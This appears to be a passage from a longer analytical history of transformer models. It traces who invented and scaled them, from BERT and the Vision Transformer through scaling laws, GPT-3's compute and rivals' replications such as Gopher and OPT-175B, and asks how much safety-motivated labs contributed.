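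A month later researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington showed that much of this gain was possible without a new idea. For RoBERTa they kept BERT's network almost as it was, trained it for longer on ten times as much text, dropped the task of judging whether one passage followed another, and hid different words on each pass. RoBERTa matched or beat XLNet. This was an early sign that more data and computing would improve results, and it came from labs without a safety mission.

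Google put BERT into its search engine in October 2019, at first for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States and a year later for nearly every search in English. Although Google had invented the transformer, Google Translate switched to a transformer encoder only in 2020, and it kept a recurrent decoder because that produced text faster.

"Attention Is All You Need" had more than 150,000 citations by 2026, which places it among the ten most-cited papers of the century. Many of those citations only credit the source of the design, so the count is a better measure of how common transformers have become in research than of how much any one field gained from them.

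### Images, speech and proteins

A transformer can process anything that can be turned into a sequence of vectors, but images make very long sequences. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if each were a token, every attention head in every layer would have to make about 2.5 billion comparisons. In June 2020 OpenAI avoided this by drastically shrinking the images for Image GPT, which predicted them pixel by pixel.

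Google Brain's Vision Transformer, published that October, cuts the full picture into 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which means about 38,000 comparisons. Each square contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector. An ordinary transformer encoder then processes the vectors. Trained on 1.3 million labelled images, the network did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, whose design already suits images because they combine each pixel with its neighbours. Pretrained on 300 million images, it did better. A group in Lausanne had already tried squares of 2 by 2 pixels, which are only practical for small pictures, so the idea did not depend on Google alone.

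Facebook's DETR, from May 2020, finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. Older detectors proposed many overlapping boxes and removed duplicates with hand-written rules. DETR first runs a convolutional network over the picture, then uses a transformer to produce 100 candidate objects at once, most of which it labels as "no object". The candidates exchange information through attention, so the network can learn not to report the same object twice. DETR was about as accurate overall as a well-tuned older detector, better on large objects and worse on small ones.

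The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had a transformer for speech recognition by 2018. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) applied BERT's pretraining method to sound. It hid stretches of a recording and trained the network to pick the right replacement from a set of candidates. After pretraining on 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to get fewer than one word in ten wrong on a standard test.

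DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape a protein folds into, is the most impressive example outside language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends on its folded shape. AlphaFold 2 starts with a table in which each row is the same protein in a different species. Two positions that tend to change together from row to row probably touch in the folded protein. The network applies attention along the rows and columns, and keeps a grid with an entry for every pair of positions. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best entrant.

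| Work | Date | Made at | Applied to | Safety-motivated, narrow list | Safety-motivated, wide list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-Transformer | 2018 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Speech | No | No |
| ERNIE | Apr 2019 | Baidu | Chinese text | No | No |
| XLNet | Jun 2019 | Carnegie Mellon, Google | Text | No | No |
| RoBERTa | Jul 2019 | Facebook, Univ. of Washington | Text | No | No |
| DETR | May 2020 | Facebook | Images | No | No |
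| Image GPT | Jun 2020 | OpenAI | Images | Yes | Yes |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Jun 2020 | Facebook | Speech | No | No |
| Vision Transformer | Oct 2020 | Google | Images | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Nov 2020 | DeepMind | Proteins | No | Yes |

AlphaFold 2 is the only case here where a lab on the wide list was far ahead of everyone else. The University of Washington published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, the following July, but its team had heard DeepMind present the main ideas, and its predictions were less accurate. Without DeepMind, biologists might have waited much longer for such a system, but the lack of AlphaFold 2 would not have delayed language models, since none of them depended on it.

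### Whose inventions the largest models used

Nine well-known papers can't establish proportions. For large language models, a better guide is the adoption count by Cottier and colleagues, in which OpenAI's total was about a third of Google's. Starting from a survey by other researchers, they picked out techniques for designing, pretraining and adapting language models. They looked for the earliest paper that introduced each technique, following citations in the survey and in the papers on the models, and noted where its authors worked. Then they checked the papers on the ten largest documented models for evidence that the developers had used each technique, and counted each use of a technique in a model as one adoption.

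They ended up with 26 innovations that had at least one company behind them and at least one adoption. Google, not counting DeepMind, had 14 innovations and 55 adoptions. OpenAI had five innovations and 19 adoptions, and Meta had three innovations and 13 adoptions. All three averaged about four adoptions per innovation, so Google led because it had more innovations in use.

Google leads partly because the list splits related ideas into separate entries. "Attention Is All You Need" supplies three: the transformer, its encoder-decoder form, and the waves that mark word order. Google's program for writing Wikipedia articles supplies two more, the decoder-only transformer and its training on next-word prediction. All ten models are transformers, so the general transformer entry alone must account for ten adoptions. Without it, Google's total is 45, still more than twice OpenAI's.

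OpenAI's position is less secure. Cottier and colleagues note that OpenAI would fall behind Meta if they removed one entry, "prompting for in-context learning" (putting examples of a task into the request), which they credit to the GPT-3 paper. That entry must therefore account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions. They can reasonably count it as an invention, because few people expected it to work so well, but it is less clearly an invention than a new kind of layer would be.

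Credit for some innovations depends on how shared affiliations are counted. The transformer's rescaling method came from the University of Toronto, but Cottier and colleagues assign it to Google, where Geoffrey Hinton, one of its three authors, also worked. Their list's source for relative position information is a paper from Carnegie Mellon and Google, and training on human preferences came from OpenAI and DeepMind together. They gave every company involved in a publication full credit, but they do not state a rule for shared innovations. The problem is common. For example, the list of models on PyTorch's website credits RoBERTa to Facebook alone.

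Even the origin of an innovation can be hard to establish. Later developers moved the rescaling step ahead of each layer's main operation, which makes large models more stable to train. The study traces this change to a Facebook paper, the earliest use in a transformer that the researchers could find, while Nvidia's team credited GPT-2 and BERT.

The choice of models probably matters more. The study leaves out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because their makers disclosed too little about them. None of the ten remaining models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Three came from DeepMind, two from Meta, and one each from Google, Baidu, Huawei, the Chinese server maker Inspur, and Microsoft and Nvidia together. A lab is likely to use its own inventions, so leaving out OpenAI's largest models probably lowers OpenAI's total. The count also stops in June 2023, so it excludes later inventions, including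 the training methods behind the reasoning models OpenAI introduced in 2024.

Excluding inventions that came only from universities has the opposite effect. Neither the training procedure Adam nor the Montreal group's attention mechanism counts for anyone.

DeepMind ranks below Meta, so it has at most 13 adoptions. That gives OpenAI and DeepMind at most 32 together, well short of Google's 55, and the ranking holds on both the wide and narrow lists. Cottier and colleagues ask readers to treat the results on innovations with particular caution and call some of their choices "somewhat arbitrary". Objections to these choices seem unlikely to change Google's first place, but they could change the ratio of one to three. Adoption counts also don't measure importance, since each use of the wave-based encoding of word order counts as much as each use of the scaling laws that persuaded people to train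 much larger models.

The same study's publication data suggest that OpenAI's influence came through a small number of papers. OpenAI had published 163 papers by June 2023, with an average of 125 citations each in the year of publication and the three years after. DeepMind's 755 papers averaged 91 citations, Meta's 3,329 averaged 56 and Google's 10,094 averaged 43. Other researchers paid close attention to OpenAI's papers, but companies without a safety mission published far more.

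### Google's patent

Google could have tried to use patents to restrict use of the transformer. It applied for one in May 2017, before the paper came out, and the US patent office granted it in October 2019, naming all eight authors as inventors. The main claim describes a network with both an encoder and a decoder, so BERT and the GPT models, which have only one of the two, may fall outside it. Google later obtained a separate patent on a decoder-only version.

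Google is not known to have sued anyone over either patent. It released tensor2tensor and BERT under a licence that also covers any Google patents the code relies on, though this may not protect someone who writes a transformer from scratch. Large technology companies often hold patents mainly to deter others from suing them, and that may have been Google's only aim. The transformer spread as fast as it did partly because Google chose not to restrict its use. If Google had demanded fees or refused permission, other labs might have stayed with convolutional or recurrent networks for longer, or looked for designs that the patents didn't cover.

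### Where the eight authors went

All eight of the transformer's authors eventually left Google, most of them to start companies.

| Author | Left | Went on to |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-found NEAR, which began in AI and turned to blockchains |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Co-found Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Join OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, then return to Google in 2024 |
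| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-found Inceptive, which designs RNA molecules for medicines |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-found Adept and then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-found Adept and Essential AI with Vaswani, then join Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-found Sakana AI in Tokyo |

Shazeer left after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. To get him back, Google agreed to a deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and made him one of the technical leaders of its Gemini models.

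Of the transformer's inventors, only Kaiser and Parmar went to safety-motivated labs, and both arrived too late to have brought the design with them. OpenAI had already built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 without employing any of the inventors when Kaiser joined.

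## Who scaled the transformer before and up to GPT-3

OpenAI could build GPT-3 without any of the transformer's inventors because the design was public and the team barely altered it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2, with more parameters, training text and compute. Their only change to the network was to have each position in alternate layers attend to only some of the other positions, mainly its neighbours.

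The size of a transformer depends mostly on how many layers it has and how long its vectors are. Each layer has four square matrices for attention and, in the small network that follows, two more that are each four times as large. With vectors of *d* entries that makes 12*d*² parameters per layer, so a network of *L* layers has about

*N* ≈ 12 *L* *d*²

parameters. GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 entries, which gives 1.5 billion. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 entries, which gives 174 billion. OpenAI doubled the number of layers, made the vectors nearly eight times as long, and ended up with a network almost 120 times the size.

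### Six operations per parameter per token

People who compare training runs usually estimate the compute with a short formula, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived from the structure of the network:

*C* ≈ 6 *N* *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. When a token passes through the network, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six operations per parameter for each token.

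OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

The formula leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys, which use no parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, including them would raise the formula's result for GPT-3 by only about 1.4%, because the model's vectors are long compared with the 2,048 tokens it can handle at once.

An encoder-decoder such as Google's T5 needs a smaller multiplier. Input tokens pass through the encoder and output tokens through the decoder, so each token uses only about half of the parameters. Brown and colleagues therefore counted three operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters and processed a trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

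GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T5 but took only 9.5 times as much compute to train, partly because T5 processed more than three times as many tokens.

### Who had the largest model

The table lists the best-known large models from GPT-1 to the month after GPT-3. The compute figures come from Brown and colleagues, and a dash means they gave none. DeepMind made none of these models, so the fourth column is the same under the narrow and wide lists of safety-motivated labs.

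| Date | Model | Made at | Safety-motivated lab | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | Yes | 117 million | – |
| Oct 2018 | BERT, larger | Google | No | 340 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Yes | 1.5 billion | Between 10²¹ and 10²² |
| Jul 2019 | RoBERTa, larger | Facebook, Univ. of Washington | No | 355 million | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
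| Sep 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | No | 8 billion | – |
| Oct 2019 | T5, largest | Google | No | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Jan 2020 | Meena | Google | No | 2.6 billion | – |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | No | 17 billion | – |
| Apr 2020 | Blender, largest | Facebook | No | 9.4 billion | – |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Yes | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jun 2020 | GShard | Google | No | 600 billion, few used per token | – |

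GPT-1 was never the largest model. Google's big translation transformer of 2017 already had 213 million parameters, and Google researchers had trained an LSTM with more than a billion in 2016. BERT became the largest pretrained transformer in October 2018, with almost three times as many parameters as GPT-1. GPT-2 passed BERT four months later, with more than four times as many parameters.

OpenAI then had the largest model for about seven months. Nvidia overtook it with a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Google's T5 was more than a third larger than Nvidia's model, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG was about 50% larger than T5. For the eight months before GPT-3, companies without a safety mission always had the largest model. GPT-3 was ten times the size of Turing-NLG.

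These comparisons cover dense models, which use all their parameters for every token (or half of them, in an encoder-decoder). GShard, a Google system for translating among many languages, is sparse. It contains many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a couple of them, so it can store a lot of information without much more compute. Google had already built an LSTM of this kind with over 100 billion parameters in 2017. GPT-3 was therefore not the first network with more than 100 billion parameters, and it was the largest for no more than a month. But total parameter counts mean little for sparse models, because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

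GPT-3 looks less exceptional in terms of compute. Facebook's RoBERTa used eight times as much as BERT, Google's T5 used nearly eight times as much as RoBERTa, and GPT-3 used about nine and a half times as much as T5. On these figures, OpenAI's increase was only a little larger than the previous two, and T5 came out within three months of RoBERTa.

Even the last factor may be too high, because the comparison leaves out some runs. The missing run most likely to matter is Meena, a chatbot described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Meena has only 2.6 billion parameters, but a model can be trained on the same text many times. According to the survey *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), its training data was 40 billion words of conversation, or very roughly 55 billion tokens. One pass over that data would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, so after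 about forty passes Meena would have used more compute than T5. T5 may therefore not have been the largest training run before GPT-3.

### Baidu, MIT and OpenAI on the returns to size

Between 2017 and 2020, three groups found that they could use smaller experiments to predict how much better a model would be if a lab doubled its spending on it. Two of the three had no connection with a safety-motivated lab.

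For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on different amounts of data. They took a standard dataset for each of four tasks (translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition) and cut it into portions of about 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. For each portion, they searched for the size of network that did best on unseen data. The experiments used as much computing as a single GPU would do in about fifty years.

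In every task, the error followed a power law,

error ≈ *a* *D*^(−*b*)

where *D* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Theorists had mostly expected *b* to be 0.5 or 1, but the measured values ran from 0.07 to 0.35. For translation, with an LSTM that used attention, *b* was 0.128. Doubling the data then multiplies the error by 2^(−0.128) ≈ 0.915, a reduction of 8.5%. Halving the error takes about 225 times as much data, whereas with *b* = 0.5 it would take only four times as much. Progress by this route is expensive but steady, and Hestness and colleagues suggested that developers use such curves to set accuracy targets, estimate costs and decide whether to collect more data.

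They also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that held in general, a better design would have the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, and someone with a worse design could catch up by collecting more data.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the size of the network and the amount of data together. Jonathan Rosenfeld was at MIT, and his co-authors were at York University in Canada, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. They used six collections of images and three of text, and trained between 42 and 49 combinations of network and data for each. The core of their formula is

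error ≈ *a* *D*^(−*α*) + *b* *N*^(−*β*) + *c*

The first term shrinks with more data and the second with more parameters, while *c* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data and parameters. Enlarging a network therefore stops helping once a lack of data causes most of the remaining error.

The important test was whether small experiments could predict the results of large ones. The team fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and then predicted the error of full-size networks trained on all the data. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, and on a set of Wikipedia articles, the predictions were off by less than 5% on average. But the largest language model in the study, a variant of the transformer, had only 41 million parameters, about a third as many as GPT-1.

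Kaplan and colleagues studied the transformer over a much wider range. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent words and positions, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had rated well. They also varied the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the number of heads and other settings. The shape of the network made little difference to the error. A network with only six very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one shaped like GPT-2, with 48 layers.

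Size made a large and regular difference. The fitted laws were

error ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

when the number of parameters is the only constraint, and

error ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

when compute is the only constraint and the developers divide it in the best way between parameters and data. Here *C* is in petaflop/s-days, each worth 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95. The second law held over eight orders of magnitude, from the smallest amount of compute to one about a hundred million times larger.

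Its prediction for GPT-3, whose training run took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, is an error of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76. Since the error is the average of −ln *p*, the model should typically give the correct next token a probability of about *e*^(−1.76) ≈ 0.17. With a hundredth of the compute, the error would be 2.22 and the typical probability 0.11. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed the trend for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight departure, and their own fitted curve gives 1.73 for the full model. The two curves come from different collections of text, so their close agreement is partly luck.

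Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this advice. One of GPT-3's smaller versions, with 2.7 billion parameters, is more than seven times the size of the larger RoBERTa but took only slightly more compute to train, because it processed far fewer tokens. (Researchers later corrected the balance in favour of more text.)

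"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared transformers with LSTMs trained on the same text with the same 1,024-token context, which bears on how much scaling depended on Google's invention. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but they fell behind on later tokens, where good prediction depends on using more of the preceding text. This fits poorly with Baidu's finding that a model's design shifts the error curve without changing its slope, though Hestness and colleagues at Baidu were comparing other networks.

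Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to their own, and said the MIT paper made similar predictions but came out after they had finished. If so, two groups reached the same result separately within a few months, and the discovery did not depend on OpenAI. The Baidu paper cites a 2016 paper on Baidu's speech recogniser, with Dario Amodei as first author, in which errors fell as a power law as the training data grew. Amodei had therefore seen the pattern at a company without a safety mission before he supervised the work on scaling laws at OpenAI.

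### What OpenAI could take from others

Large technology companies, as well as the small safety-motivated lab OpenAI, thought larger models were worth building. By the spring of 2020, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each trained a dense transformer at least five times the size of GPT-2. Facebook's was the largest version of Blender, the chatbot described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020).

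These companies also had to fit such models onto their chips. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, while the Nvidia V100 GPUs that OpenAI used held at most 32. There are two main ways to spread a model that large over many chips. Google's GPipe puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* (2019) splits the matrices inside each layer. If a matrix has 12,288 columns, two GPUs can hold 6,144 each, compute half of the result's entries, and then exchange results. OpenAI combined the two approaches for GPT-3. Two OpenAI researchers wrote an early version of its system, so the company may not have needed Nvidia's code, but Nvidia had shown publicly that the method worked for billions of parameters.

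The hardware also came from outside OpenAI, which trained GPT-3 on a GPU cluster that Microsoft provided. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that the T5 team had also used. OpenAI cut this text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by training a program to recognise pages resembling its Reddit-linked collection, favouring pages that scored well, and removing near-duplicates. It then added that collection, books and Wikipedia, and sampled these smaller sources more heavily relative to their size.

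### The forecast, the bet and examples in the prompt

OpenAI added, among other things, a reason to make the next model ten times larger. Baidu's curves and MIT's formula applied to networks far smaller than the leading models of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had measured the kind of model OpenAI wanted to enlarge, at sizes up to that of GPT-2, on the kind of text it would train on. According to the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would bring further gains, and used the scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI later used the method to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute.

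Still, the forecast for GPT-3 was far from certain. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held. They also saw that two of the laws must eventually contradict each other, because the error predicted from compute would fall below the lowest error achievable with the recommended amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that range, so by their estimate the trend could have broken before training ended.

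Other people's results were discouraging. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Nvidia's Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 points higher on the test. Another group of researchers concluded from this small gain that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", as Brown and colleagues report. Gwern, who favoured scaling, also thought that the results from Meena, T5, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG together suggested the gains from scaling were starting to shrink.

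OpenAI was therefore betting a lot on a disputed trend. Gwern puts the cost of training at about $5 million, which was trivial for Google but substantial for OpenAI. When the team found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, it could not afford to train the model again, so it estimated how much the leak had inflated each score. For most tests the effect seems to have been small.

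OpenAI also changed what people did with a trained model. The other labs mostly built large models to fine-tune them, to hold conversations or to translate. GPT-3's users could instead put examples of a task in the prompt, which usually had room for 10 to 100 of them, without changing the model's parameters. For LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt shows several passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word, and then a new passage with a blank. The examples show that the answer must be exactly one word, which the model otherwise couldn't know.

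GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA without examples and 86.4% with them, above the previous best of 68.0%, set by Turing-NLG. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA it scored 71.2% with examples, ahead of a T5 model that Google researchers had fine-tuned for such questions (60.5%) and a system that could look up articles (68.0%). On questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, it scored only 29.9%, against 36.6% for the fine-tuned T5, though GPT-2 had scored about 4% without fine-tuning. On a deliberately tricky test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40%, close to chance.

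Larger models benefited more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the score of the smallest version of GPT-3 by almost 20%, but raised that of the largest by ten points. Across 42 tests, scores rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples. Scaling laws did not predict this, since Kaplan and colleagues had forecast only the average error. They had warned that smooth improvement in it might hide sudden-looking changes in what a model could do. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that learning from examples would also improve with size, and built GPT-3 partly to find out. Researchers who met to discuss the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

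Models much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could also learn from examples in the prompt. Given such examples, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the LAMBADA record set by Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a model six times as large. Microsoft could probably have found much of the effect in the model it already had. Alec Radford's work on GPT-2 had shown the first signs of it, so researchers elsewhere knew to look for it. That makes it more likely that someone would have found it without GPT-3, but OpenAI was the lab that tested it systematically and made it the main way of using the model.

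The people responsible for GPT-3 were largely those whose motives are in dispute. Amodei designed and led the project. He, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark all helped found Anthropic a year later. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" thanks Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both safety researchers, for early discussions of scaling language models. But it also credits Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of large models, and Radford for showing that language models could learn from examples. GPT-3 depended much more on staff concerned about safety than GPT-1 had, although OpenAI would have had some advocates of scaling without them.

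### Did the other labs believe in scaling?

Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they did not. The hypothesis is that a simple, general network will develop intelligent behaviour if it is large enough and trained on varied enough data, because that is the easiest way to predict the data well. The essay first appeared on 28 May 2020, when GPT-3 was published. Gwern has revised it since, and the passage about rival labs dates from a few months later.

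In Gwern's view, Google Brain and DeepMind had the people, chips and money to build GPT-3 but lacked the conviction. Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and built large sparse models such as GShard because it hoped to use them in Google Translate. DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis. It believed general intelligence would require researchers to find the right algorithms one at a time, somewhat as the brain has specialised parts, and it would scale up each one only after it worked. OpenAI could not beat DeepMind at that, so it had little to lose by betting that scale was enough.

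A lack of money seems a poor explanation for the others' restraint. Gwern points out that OpenAI had estimated the compute for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 used nearly three years later. DeepMind was willing to pay for scale when it trusted the method, and it apparently did not trust next-token prediction as much.

The record of 2018 to 2020 fits less well with the claim about Google Brain. Google twice held the lead in model size, with BERT and T5, and the T5 team chose its largest model after finding that size mattered more than most details of training. (Google Brain worked too closely with Google's other researchers for it to make much sense to separate them here.) The GShard team cited the Baidu paper on scaling. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google Brain found that the better their chatbot, Meena, predicted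 the next token, the more sensible and specific people judged its replies to be. Meena scored 72% on this measure and people scored 86%, and the team suggested that better prediction alone might close the gap. This is close to the scaling hypothesis, applied to conversation. Gwern partly acknowledges this by making an exception for Quoc Le's group, which produced Meena.

Many people at Google therefore believed that larger models would be better. They may still have doubted that a model ten times larger would be worth the price, and Gwern has stronger evidence for that doubt. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the announcement of GPT-3, Gwern counted no new dense model larger than Turing-NLG. But five months is little time for a lab to choose a design, prepare the data, reserve the chips and finish a long training run, and companies do not announce every model they train. A lab's publications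 also don't reliably show what it believes. Google may have expected GPT-3 to work but seen no product in it.

Gwern probably overstates one part of the case for GPT-3's importance, writing in the essay that it halved GPT-2's error, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number uses base-2 logarithms, while the second appears to use natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws do. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's error was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. This is roughly what the scaling law predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. It also makes GPT-3's improvement in learning from examples more surprising, because a modest gain in prediction came with a large gain in usefulness.

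In the essay, Gwern also predicted that few organisations would change their approach even after seeing GPT-3, because they lacked belief rather than money. This prediction can test his account of the rival labs, since labs that were close to building such a model anyway should have followed quickly.

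## How quickly others matched GPT-3

Gwern counted rival models on 26 October 2020, slightly too early to include Gopher, DeepMind's dense language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours that November and December but didn't publish the result for another year, so outsiders couldn't know that anyone had caught up with OpenAI.

This kind of lag measures how quickly a lab can build a model after someone else has shown that it is worth building, not whether the lab would have built it unprompted. Before May 2020, anyone who wanted to train a GPT-3 had to spend millions of dollars on a disputed forecast. Afterwards they could read GPT-3's scores, copy its layer sizes and learning rates, and know roughly what performance to expect for the money. Labs that caught up quickly must have had the chips and engineers, or a fast way to get them, but without GPT-3's example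 they might have used them on something else for years.

A long lag is also ambiguous, because it includes any time before a lab starts work. Meta published OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. It took about 78 days to build the model and another four months to evaluate it and write it up. On those figures, Meta started roughly 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which accounts for most of the two-year lag.

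### Which models count, and how long they took

The most detailed evidence is in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He later led the count of whose inventions the largest models used.

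Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it is dense, learned to predict text one token at a time, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He found 13 such models up to 1 September 2022, including GPT-3. He studied nine models closely, including two that did not meet the definition but were interesting for other reasons.

By his count, DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. No one published a successful deliberate copy until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the announcement. OPT-175B was also the first model as good as GPT-3 whose parameters outsiders could obtain, though they had to apply to Meta for them.

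The seven months run from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put the two models' completions 14 months apart. Their publications were 19 months apart. The seven-month gap measures how fast DeepMind could react, but the 14-month gap is a better guide to how far ahead OpenAI had been.

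The 23-month figure may be too low. OPT-175B was on average about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for a match. Practitioners complained that it was much worse in actual use, and Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication.

### What it cost to follow

Cottier's estimates for the original and the copy, with 90% intervals for the costs, are:

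| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Gwern's figure of $5 million for GPT-3 is at the bottom of Cottier's range. The final run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much, mainly because Meta had newer chips. Nvidia's A100 is up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used, and the two cost about the same to rent in 2022. Meta could also use methods and software that others had published in the meantime.

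The price fell again in March 2022, when DeepMind published a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text. Cottier put GPT-3's size and training text into DeepMind's fitted formula, which predicted an error of about 2.00. He then looked for the cheapest combination with the same predicted error and found a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³

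A final training run using a third of GPT-3's compute would cost about $1 million on rented chips, or $0.3 million for a company with its own chips, according to one estimate. The resulting model's scores on particular tasks might still differ from GPT-3's.

Compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, according to Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, followed by finding people who could train such large models. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost far less than salaries. Skill could partly make up for a smaller compute budget. Cottier thought that only three to seven labs in the world could have replicated GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, but that with $10 million, four people could have done it if they had two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion parameters.

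He was 85% confident that no university, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model alone in GPT-3's first two years. Every known case involved a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million. Most of the groups that had improved on BERT did not fit that description, but companies in several countries did.

### The models that followed

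The table lists the models that followed GPT-3 and matter most here. The last column gives Cottier's judgement, which can only be rough for models trained mainly on Chinese or Korean.

| Announced | Model | Made at | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and Recurrent AI | 207 billion | Worse |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | Perhaps as good |
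| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Similar or better |
| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 billion | Apparently better |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Better |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Worse |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Much better |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | About equal |
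| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Similar |
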